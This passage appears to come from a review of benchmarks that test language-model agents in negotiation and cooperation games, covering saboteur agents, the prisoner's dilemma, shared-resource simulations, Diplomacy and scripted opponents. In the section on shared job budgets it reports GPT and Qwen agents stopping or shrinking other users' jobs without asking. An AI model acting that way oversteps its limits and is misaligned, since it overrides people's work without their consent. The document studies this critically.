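The agents behaved as instructed. A greedy environmental group held out for more points than a compromising one, and the union did worse when the saboteur was told to target it. Qwen2.5-72B was greedier than GPT-4o mini. In the last round, its greedy agent was 24.85 points ahead of the group's score, compared with 12.86 for GPT-4o mini's.

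The effect on the group is much less clear. A greedy company reduced agreement for all three models, as one would expect when the greedy party also writes the final deal. But GPT-4o mini reached agreement in 90% of games with a saboteur and 55% without one. Agreement rose similarly with a greedy environmental group. Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties in those games may have conceded earlier or formed broader coalitions, but they did not test this.

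The scoring may also have differed between the two studies. In the replication, GPT-4o mini satisfied all six parties in 5% of its games with a named victim. That would be impossible if the saboteur needed more than 100 points, so the replication probably used the saboteur's ordinary minimum, which makes a passing deal easier to find. The GPT-4 figures in these two rows may therefore not be comparable with the rest.

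### Rankings that change with the game

Abdelnabi and colleagues had tested only GPT-4 on the new games. Pollo and colleagues ran three more models on all of them, 20 times each, and found that the models' ranking depended on the game. The scores are again percentages of games with a passing deal.

| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
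| Base, with new names | 86 | 55 | 60 | 95 |
| Game 1 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| Game 2 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Game 3 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be luck. Mistral-Small's lead over Qwen2.5-72B in game 2 is two games out of 20. Mistral-Small's sharp drop in game 3 is harder to attribute to luck, because it had nearly matched GPT-4 in the base game and game 3 was among the easiest for GPT-4. A tester who used only the base game would have thought Mistral-Small and GPT-4 were about equally good.

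The instructions for the private notes made as much difference as the choice of game. Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four instructions, which told agents to score earlier deals, infer the others' preferences, list candidate deals and plan ahead. Across these combinations, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's ranged only from 80% to 95%. The original study chose the combination that worked best for GPT-4 and used it to compare GPT-4 with other models, which may have disadvantaged the others.

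These results also weaken the evidence about theory of mind. Telling GPT-4o mini to infer the other parties' preferences raised its success rate from 5% to 60% when the prompt included the other three instructions, but lowered it from 65% to 25% when the prompt included none of them. Because the instruction's effect depends so much on the text around it, it is a poor test of whether a model needs to understand the other parties.

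The original study also reported that GPT-3.5 agents leaked their secret scores at a rate of 25%, while GPT-4 agents never did, and interpreted the leaks as a sign of weak theory of mind. Both replications traced most of the leaks in their own runs to missing tags. Agents had to mark their public message with tags, and if a model left them out, the program sent its private notes to everyone. After Pollo and colleagues corrected this, the leak rate of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 69% to zero. Some of the original leaks were probably real, since the published transcripts include GPT-3.5 citing its scores in public answers, but the published rates are weak evidence of whether a model can keep a secret.

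The games are also less varied than they look. All five are about construction projects, and so were ten more that Pollo and colleagues generated with the original instructions. When they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the instructions, they got negotiations over a military budget and planning a conference.

The claim that the game's difficulty is easy to adjust held up well. As in the original study, lower minimum scores and fewer parties made agreement more common. This is useful because the base game, with its original minimums, is probably too easy to separate the best models of late 2026, at least on the five-party score. Two open models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model and released in January 2025 passed the base game 90% and 95% of the time, even in compressed form. They satisfied all six parties in 65% and 55% of games.

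### A program that cannot talk

The most telling comparison in the replication involves no language model. Abdelnabi and colleagues had included a simple rule-based program as a baseline, but they didn't publish its code, and Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce its results. They wrote their own version, which works like this:

1. Start with a random deal.
2. Pick a party. If the deal gives it less than its minimum, go through the issues in random order, changing each one to the option that party likes best, and stop as soon as it reaches its minimum.
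3. Hand the revised deal to another party, which does the same. The company goes last.

The program never sends a message or guesses what anyone wants. Its results, in per cent, compare with GPT-4's as follows.

| Game | GPT-4, at least five parties | Program, at least five parties | GPT-4, all six | Program, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81 | 63 | 33 | 47 |
| Game 1 | 65 | 79 | 10 | 70 |
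| Game 2 | 70 | 68 | 40 | 58 |
| Game 3 | 86 | 83 | 81 | 82 |

The program scores higher than GPT-4 on deals that satisfy everyone in all four games, though only by a point in game 3. GPT-4 leads on the benchmark's main score in three of the four. The program probably does well at satisfying all six parties because each one stops as soon as it has enough, which leaves most of the others' gains intact. GPT-4 had less reason to satisfy the sixth party because a deal could pass without it.

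The percentages may also measure slightly different things. For the original baseline, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the program from many starting points and calculated its success rate over the distinct deals it reached. Pollo and colleagues say they changed only the order of the issues. If so, 47% is the share of distinct final deals that satisfied everyone, and a bad deal that the program reached a hundred times would count only once. GPT-4's 33% is a share of games. The gap in game 1 is wide enough that this may not matter, but a one-point lead is too small to show which did better.

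Despite these doubts, the program's results support what the job example suggested, that players can score well without modeling their partners. A high score is therefore weak evidence of social reasoning. The program had no more information than the language models did, since it reads each party's table only on that party's turn.

A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks social reasoning. GPT-4 may have understood the other parties and still failed to satisfy all six, because it misjudged how much to ask for or settled for five. The program's success doesn't mean that it could replace a negotiator. It assumes that every party is honest about its minimum and stops asking for changes once that minimum is met. A greedy party that kept changing issues until it had its ideal deal would undo everyone else's gains, and the program couldn't detect this or reject the changes. Pollo and colleagues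 point out that such a program may miss much of what human negotiators do, such as deceiving others or holding back information.

García and colleagues found a different shortcut. They had the company's agent write a final deal without hearing from the others. GPT-4o mini passed the base game in 90% of attempts this way, compared with 80% when all six agents talked, although there were only ten runs of each. The researchers conclude that the benchmark doesn't measure communication or negotiation. That seems right for communication, at least in the default games with no greedy or hostile parties. But the lone agent did have to infer what an environmental group or a tourism department would accept, even if it relied on stereotypes, while the rule-based program doesn't have to infer other parties' aims at all.

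Researchers who build negotiating programs had met this problem before. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) describes earlier work on MiCRO, a strategy that does not model its opponent. MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from four editions of a yearly competition by exploiting regularities in the competition's scenarios.

In one tournament, shippers and carriers bargained over freight prices. Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters lost to the two strongest conventional programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One model did badly mainly because it kept exceeding a 90-second time limit. These were fairly small open models, so the result doesn't show how the best models of 2026 would have done, but language skill again did not decide the score.

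### When the parties really vote

In the scoreable games, the program accepts or refuses the final deal for the other five parties by comparing it with their minimums, so they never vote. García and colleagues point out that this leaves all the power with the company, since the others can only try to persuade it. It also means that an agent can't mistakenly vote for a bad final deal. Some newer benchmarks remove these restrictions by having agents vote. Another, *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026), does so by having them make a series of binding commitments instead of one final deal.

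*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) builds on the scoreable games but has five agents vote on every proposal, with four votes needed to pass. One of the five had the secret goal of making the talks fail. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but the rate of invalid agreements, in which an agent had accepted less than its own minimum, was 67.8%. With reasoning switched on, it reached agreement in 95.5% of games, and the invalid rate was 14.7%. A benchmark that cast the agents' votes automatically would have missed these errors.

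The same agents played 20 games in a row, and in some conditions they scored each other's trustworthiness after each one. By the fifth game, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. Identifying the saboteur did not by itself lead to significantly more agreements, even though every game had a deal that the four honest parties could have passed without the saboteur. Grok reached more agreements when the researchers also told it how to use the scores. In one set of games, its agreement rate rose from 35.5% to 66% with the same trust scores and new instructions. Random scores with those instructions brought no significant gain over having no scores, so the information about the saboteur mattered. Gemini identified the saboteur at least as well but gained less from the instructions. This resembles the gap between prediction and action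 that Riemer and colleagues found.

The number of votes required also affects whether a deal harms one of the parties. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three GPT-4.1 agents negotiated for three groups with conflicting interests. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and every one of them left one group worse off than no deal. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both were good for all three groups. Majority rule would rank far ahead on deal rate. The scoreable games' five-of-six rule also allows deals that harm one party, and learning to pass the test would do little to discourage an agent from making them.

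A full record of the votes can still mislead. In another of Ali's games, played by Qwen3-Next-80B under a unanimity rule, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if talks failed. The second group's agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first agent, the only one that could make an offer, proposed 77, 33 and 71, and the second voted it down. The voting record shows the second agent blocking a deal, although it had suggested one that was better for every group than no deal.

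This was typical. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the agent at risk of a loss had asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. Without extra help, the proposer rarely put such a plan to a vote, so only six games ended in agreement. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 did. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one about half the time. The voters made no mistakes. They approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the agent that stood to lose vetoed the other 83.

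## What do cooperation games test?

In cooperation games, players repeatedly choose whether to hold back or to take more or let the others down. Everyone does well if all the players hold back, but each does better by not holding back. There is nothing to divide and no deal to reach. These games could show whether a model can build trust, settle on a shared habit or keep a group to a limit. However, a player can also score well by following some simple rules that ignore the other players' aims.

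### Betrayal and taking turns

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| You defect | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Defecting earns 10 points instead of 8 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two selfish players who meet once should therefore both defect and get 5 each, although both would get 8 if they cooperated. Playing repeatedly gives them a reason to cooperate, because a player can punish a betrayal in the next round. In theory, that reason disappears if both know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. Cooperating in the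 round before then can't affect what happens in the last one, so both defect in that round too, and so on back to the first.

A coordination game poses a different problem. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| | Other picks football | Other picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| You pick football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| You pick ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

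In this game, neither player gains by choosing differently from the other, because a mismatch gives both nothing. They only have to settle whose preferred option to choose. People who play repeatedly often take turns, which earns each of them 85 points over ten rounds.

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models play 144 games of this size against each other, for ten rounds each. The models read the rules and the history of play and answered with a single letter, so they couldn't talk to each other. A model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 did best overall, scoring 0.87 on games like the prisoner's dilemma and 0.80 on the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes.

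This way of scoring rewards selfishness. In one prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 faced a script that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in every remaining round. With the payoffs above, that earns GPT-4 90 points and the script 10. If GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating, it would have earned 72 and the script 82. Defecting therefore raised its own score by 18 points and lowered the pair's total by 54. GPT-4 probably hadn't reasoned backwards from the final round, because it played no differently when the game was about to end or when the chance of another round changed.

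Inflexibility also lowered GPT-4's score in the Battle of the Sexes. It played a script that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of a possible 85. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the script's next move, it was right from the fifth round on. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting and acting in rock, paper, scissors.

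Small changes to the prompt greatly changed how GPT-4 played. When it had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns from the fifth round. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again after a betrayal. They also tried the prediction step in games with 195 people. In the Battle of the Sexes, it improved coordination and people's scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, it led to slightly more mutual cooperation but no clear change in scores.

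The prisoner's dilemma could show whether a model returns favours and forgives, and the Battle of the Sexes whether it can form a convention with a partner. But tit for tat, a program that copies the other player's last move, does well in many repeated prisoner's dilemmas without taking into account what the other player wants. In the Battle of the Sexes, a script that alternates would match the alternating opponent just as easily if it started on the right option.

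Stronger reasoning may even lower cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning across six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms, and in repeated play, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. A model may therefore defect even when it understands the game well.

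The prisoner's dilemma is also so famous that a model may recognise it and recite a textbook answer, as GPT-4 seems to have done in the ultimatum game. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) therefore first measures cooperation using a neutral description of the game that avoids its usual language. A high average score across many games could come from general skill at games, with little cooperation involved. GTBench (Duan and colleagues, 2024), for example, combines the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a negotiation game with tic-tac-toe, Nim and a simple form of poker.

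### Sharing a lake

With more than two players, the usual test is a shared resource that everyone can overuse. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim around this problem. In its fishing version, five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month works like this:

1. Every agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
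2. The simulator carries out all the catches at once and announces them. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until none are left.
3. The agents discuss what happened.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months.

From a full lake, the agents can take 50 tons a month between them, because the 50 they leave will double back to 100. If each takes 10 tons a month, each ends the year with 120. Suppose instead that each asks for 12:

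| Month | Tons at the start | Tons caught | Tons left | Tons after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

They each ask for two extra tons a month, which empties the lake in the third month and leaves them with an average of 32 tons each. They could still have saved the lake in the second month by cutting their catch to 6 tons each, because the remaining 50 tons would have been enough to fill it again.

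GovSim also has a version with sheep on a pasture and one with factories polluting a river, both with the same underlying mathematics. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model. These are the models that kept the resource alive for the full year at least once:

| Model | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
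| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

The other eight models in the main comparison always failed. Four of them, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of every run. The agents can't talk until after the first harvest, so these first-month failures can't be due to poor negotiation.

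Talking helped the stronger models. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, the four best models overused the resource by 22%. The researchers also tested groups of four GPT-4o agents by adding a newcomer after three months that was told to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, though, the group talked the newcomer into taking less. GovSim could therefore reveal social abilities such as persuading a greedy member to respect a limit.

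Another experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers tried to get agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a test known in moral philosophy as universalization. They added a warning to each agent's memory that stocks would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Survival rose by four months on average. But the warning also included the sustainable limit, so an agent could have done better by copying that number, without any moral reasoning.

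Piatti and colleagues also gave the models separate tests of the skills they thought the game needed. In the test that best predicted survival, a model had to choose a sustainable catch on its own (*R*² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). A test that required it to form a belief about what the others would do came second, at 0.82. With so few models, the difference between these figures means little. Still, a model that can work out how much fish to leave has most of the skill it needs to survive in the game, even if it doesn't understand the other players.

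### Later runs of the same game

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version, usually with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 survived the full year every time. GPT-4o's earlier 53.3% was an average over all three versions, of which fishing was the easiest, so the new result doesn't show that the model had improved. The surviving models still differed greatly in how well they used the lake. GPT-4-turbo caught the maximum of 120 tons per agent, while GPT-4o was so cautious that it caught only 71.

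Curvo and colleagues then mixed models in the same group. GPT-4o mini always ruined the lake in the first month when it played with copies of itself. When one GPT-4o mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first, but the others proposed a limit of 10 tons and it agreed. Those groups lasted the full year. When it joined four GPT-4-turbo agents, the groups lasted an average of only 3.7 months. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 had seemed equally good when playing with copies of themselves, so those games hadn't shown how differently they would cope with a partner that overfished. There were only a few runs of each mixture, but the results are one of the better reasons to test models with unfamiliar partners.

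The same study also tested a reversed version of the game, in which agents shared a house and had to clear away rubbish before it made the house unlivable. The mathematical structure was the same, but most of the models that had failed at the fishing game, including GPT-4o mini, succeeded at this one. Some groups discussed a rota for taking out the rubbish, which none had done for fishing. The models may have learned from human writing that housemates share chores. If so, they succeeded because they recognised a familiar situation, and the fishing score alone would have understated their ability to cooperate.

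Newer models do better, though the evidence comes from variants of GovSim. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 both sustained the resource in a related shared-resource game in all five runs, and GPT-5 used it with perfect efficiency. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishing game where each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out permanently if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. When fish were plentiful, 72.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds, but all agents survived in only 52.5% of runs.

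Rehm also let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. With plenty of fish, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose to 75%, although the evidence for this gain is weak after accounting for all the study's comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, laws made almost no difference. Agents often drafted laws to remove a member, then voted them down. When one such law was replayed, it received 8% of votes if the ballot named an agent to be removed immediately, but 55% if the removal would happen later and the ballot named no one. Because support depended so heavily on how the choice was worded, the votes aren't evidence of a settled view about whether to sacrifice one member for the rest.

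### When everyone thinks alike

An agent can get a perfect score in the fishing game without talking to anyone, by halving the stock, dividing by five and taking 10 tons. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), which proposes a method for prompting agents to reason about a shared situation, five agents each worked this out independently. *Kant-Q* (2026) reached the same result without a language model. Its program learned by trial and error which catch works best if all five agents do the same thing, and each agent caught 120 tons. Assuming that all agents act alike makes the game much easier, and the assumption would fail as soon as one agent ignored the limit.

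Thinking alike helps only when everyone should do the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services or waited. At most eight could succeed, and they did best when they spread out. With five different models, groups that had seen the same record of past successes left capacity unused. Giving each agent its own random number reduced the loss. When the whole group got the same number, some models did markedly worse, even though they chose each service about as often overall.

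By the study's calculation, nine agents choosing independently, each with the same well-chosen probability, could average 7.40 successes out of 8. Choosing at random is thus a very good strategy in this game, and it also requires no social reasoning. Copies of one model can therefore look cooperative in the fishing game and uncooperative in this one for the same reason.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

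The agents in GovSim don't act on anyone's behalf. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each act for a different user and compete for something they all need. They simulated four settings: researchers share a budget for running AI jobs, programmers share a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients share a clinic's calendar, and friends share a food order or a booking. In each, they compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everyone.

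The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings. The jobs and code figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared job budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
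| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator followed it about twice as often as the teams did.

The coordinator also had every user's request in front of it, while the team members had to pass information to each other. In the food and booking tasks, agents sent the request to whoever placed the order in at least 94% of the completed team runs, but the request reached that agent's working text before the order went through in only 47% to 67% of them. The researchers then reran failed team episodes and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, this fixed 73.1% of the failures, compared with 45.5% for rerunning without the block. Many of the failures thus came from the messaging system and the agents' haste, and an agent that understood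 its partners very well could still have failed in the same way.

In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other directly (81.0% success) than in matched runs when they could (69.5%). They still shared patient notes and a calendar. Many failures happened because agents booked an urgent patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment. New instructions, including a rule against delaying urgent patients, raised the team's success rate to 95.3%, compared with the coordinator's 84.3%.

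The job budget shows most clearly how agents treat one another. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, many agents stopped doing anything, perhaps because none took responsibility for deciding whose work mattered most. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so someone choosing a model by the group's score might pick one that cancels other people's work without asking.

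These settings could show whether an agent can weigh its own user's needs against everyone else's, but a priority list can largely replace that judgment. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priorities reached about 97% of the best value without having to negotiate over whose work came first.

### Unfamiliar company

The Concordia contest, held with the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested whether cooperation carries over to new situations. It used Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library in which agents say in ordinary language what they want to do and a language-model "game master" determines what happens. Each entrant built one agent, which the organisers placed in unfamiliar scenarios with unfamiliar partners. The scenarios had mixed motives, meaning that the characters' interests partly agreed and partly clashed. For example, friends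 had to agree on a pub, and workers had to decide whether to join a strike.

In one scenario, fruit merchants haggled. Despite the story, the scoring works as it does in NegotiationArena's price game. The buyer and seller talk, then the buyer names a price and the seller accepts or rejects it. A seller can do quite well by accepting any price above its cost, and a buyer by always offering the same fraction of what the fruit is worth to it.

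That rule would be useless in the pub or strike scenarios, so a good average across all the scenarios is better evidence of social skill than a good result in any one. The organisers' 2025 report on the contest found that agents had particular trouble where they needed to persuade others or enforce a norm.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy comes closest to real negotiation. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. Before every move, they can talk privately with each other about anything, then they all write secret orders that take effect simultaneously. An army usually can't take a defended province without support from another unit, so players need allies. But promises aren't binding, and a player who has agreed to help may attack instead. A player has to judge whom to trust, make its own promises believable, and notice when an ally would gain by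 turning on it.

Meta's Cicero (2022) was the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy at a high human level. A planning program used the conversation and the board to predict what each player would do, and chose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

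Diplomacy rewards good tactics as well as negotiation, so Cicero's results alone don't show that it was a great diplomat. Another Meta program from 2022, Diplodocus, came first in a tournament with human players in a version of the game that allows no talking. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people to separate the two skills. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had trouble persuading and deceiving them. The researchers concluded that it relied mainly on strategy.

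*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without special training, and found that larger models did best. The larger models may have been better at making alliances, or only at moving armies.

The win condition doesn't distinguish between the two. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map, and keeping a promise matters only if it helps to gain or hold a centre. One way to measure how much a model's diplomacy contributes would be to have it play the same positions without messages, much as Piatti and colleagues did with the fishing agents, and see how many fewer centres it ends up with.

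## How does the choice of score and set-up change the result?

A tester could score the candidate's agent in several ways on the two acceptable deals from the job-offer example.

| Score | Low salary, three remote days | High salary, no remote days |
|---|---|---|
| Counts towards the deal rate | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate's share of the deal's joint surplus | 44% of 80 | 75% of 20 |
| Candidate's share of the largest available surplus | 44% of 80 | 19% of 80 |
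| Efficiency | 100% | 25% |

Suppose one agent always gets the remote days and another always gets the high salary. Both have the same deal rate, but the high-salary agent has a much larger surplus share. The remote-days agent scores higher on efficiency and on the candidate's surplus divided by the 80 points available. These scores differ less when only a price is at stake, because any acceptable price creates the same joint surplus.

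*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) reports a similar conflict across more than 5,000 games and 30 models. More capable models raised joint efficiency, but they also took more of the surplus from weaker opponents. This is progress if measured by efficiency alone, but a person represented by the weaker agent may disagree.

### A scripted opponent

When two language models bargain, a poor result may be due to the model under test or to its opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that because the opposing model's goals and decision process are unknown, a tester can't trace a bad deal to a particular mistake. The paper's benchmark, TERMS-Bench, replaces the opposing model with a program whose hidden state the tester knows.

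The program buys or sells one item over up to ten rounds. At the start it draws a private price limit, a level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent sees only its own limit and the program's prices and messages. After each offer from the agent, the program works roughly like this:

1. If the offer is within its limit, it may accept. Better offers, greater urgency and a closer deadline all make this more likely.
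2. If the offer is beyond its limit and the talks have gone on for a while, it may walk away.
3. Otherwise it moves its own price part of the way towards its limit. It moves further if it is urgent or conciliatory, and less far if the agent has been making large concessions.
4. GPT-5.2 writes a message to go with the price, but can't change the price.

Every agent plays the same 1,800 episodes with the same random seeds. In a third of them, no price is acceptable to both sides. Zhang and colleagues use six measures and don't combine them into an overall score:

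- the deal rate when a deal is possible
- the agent's surplus share in the deals it closes
- its surplus share over all the episodes where a deal is possible, counting failures as zero
- how often it agrees when no acceptable price exists
- the error in its stated beliefs about the program's limit, urgency and stance
- how often it commits a serious violation, such as going past its own limit

They tested 13 language models and three simple rules. Each rule concedes a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. The table gives some of the results; a lower belief error is better.

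| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Surplus share overall | Belief error | Episodes with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.06% |
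| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Rule: concede 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | – | 0% |
| Rule: concede 10% | 94.5% | 30.7% | 29.0% | – | 0% |
| Rule: concede 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% | – | 0% |

We learn very little from the deal rate here. Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of possible deals, and the best of them only matched the rule that concedes 30% each time. Those twelve all earned more surplus than any of the three rules, so they were doing something the rules weren't. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, did worse than all three rules.

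Different models also lead on the other measures. GLM-5.1 took the most in the deals it closed, but it closed fewer deals and sometimes broke the rules. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its opponent but ranked in the middle on surplus. Only Qwen3.6-Plus made any false agreements, in 0.17% of the episodes without an acceptable price.

Zhang and colleagues also compared opponents whose messages revealed their stance with similar opponents whose messages didn't. All 13 models got less of the surplus when the messages were informative, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the loss was statistically clear for nine of them. A perfect player would do no worse with informative messages, because it could ignore them. The researchers think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. The models' estimates of the opponent also didn't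 improve over the ten rounds.

To find out why agents fell short, the researchers calculated a near-optimal way to play against the program and then gave the models extra information. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for its opponent's hidden traits closed only 1% of its gap to the near-optimal player, while telling it the traits themselves closed the whole gap. GPT-4o mini was also told the traits, but 98% of its much larger gap remained. The two models therefore seem to need different remedies. Some of Opus 4.7's shortfall may not be a fault, since no negotiator could have learned those traits for certain from the conversation.

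An agent can't persuade a scripted opponent, because the formulas that determine when the program accepts and how far it concedes have no term for what the agent writes. The agent can still learn from the program's messages, so the benchmark is a better test of pricing and inference than of argument. Zhang and colleagues say the benchmark still needs studies with people and with negotiations over several issues.

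When the researchers retested 11 of the models with Amazon price data instead of invented prices, the ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.90). The results changed much more when agents started with $100 and bought from suppliers 50 times in a row, paying running costs as they went. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had been almost level on surplus in single negotiations, but in this set-up GPT-5.5 was among five models that ended with $380 to $443 on average, while Grok 4.20 averaged $110 and went bankrupt in one of its four sessions. Four sessions are too few to be sure of the size of this gap, but small losses do add up when agents carry their money from one negotiation to the next.

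### Rankings that depend on the opponents

Agents that negotiate for people will often face other agents, and a scripted opponent can't show which model would do best among them. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, treats the choice of negotiator as a "meta-game" in which a player's only move is to pick which language model to send. The researchers estimate what each model earns against each of the others when they divide a set of items, then look for an equilibrium, a mix of models in which nobody could do better by switching to a different one.

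An invented example shows why this can give a different answer from a ranking. Three agents divide 100 points, and the table shows what the agent in each row earns.

| | Against tough | Against moderate | Against yielding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0 | 70 | 90 | 53 |
| Moderate | 30 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Yielding | 10 | 45 | 50 | 35 |

The tough agent has the best average, but only because the tournament includes the yielding agent, which no sensible user would choose. Without the yielding agent, the moderate agent leads the tough agent by 40 points to 35, although both play the same way as before.

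The equilibrium is the same with or without the yielding agent. If 40% of users send the tough agent and 60% send the moderate one, both average 42 points, and the yielding agent would average only 31. The best agent depends on what other people are using. With fewer tough agents around, a user would score more by switching to tough, and with more of them, by switching to moderate.

An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. In this one, two tough agents meet in 16% of negotiations and both get nothing, whereas everyone would average 50 points if they all sent the moderate agent. The method also needs enough games for each pairing, because a few unusual results could shift the estimated payoffs and therefore the equilibrium.

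In real tournaments too, a model's score depends on its opponents. In the bilateral-trade tournament, o3 sold on much better terms to Gemini 2.5 Flash than to a copy of itself, so a field with more models like Flash would have raised o3's average. *PieArena* fits a statistical ranking model to its matches, but a single ranking can't show every difference between pairings. Changing the game can also change how the models rank, as Pollo and colleagues found with the scoreable games.

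### Asking people which negotiation was better

All of these scores rest on a designer's view of what makes a good deal. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, based theirs partly on what people prefer. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has language models trade products such as cameras and drones in nine market settings, which include a monopoly, payment by instalments and a seller with a bad reputation. The researchers showed pairs of negotiations to 180 crowd workers, asked which was better, and fitted the weights of a buyer's score to the answers:

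MERIT = 1.01 × *CS* + 0.88 × *NP* + 1.10 × *AR*

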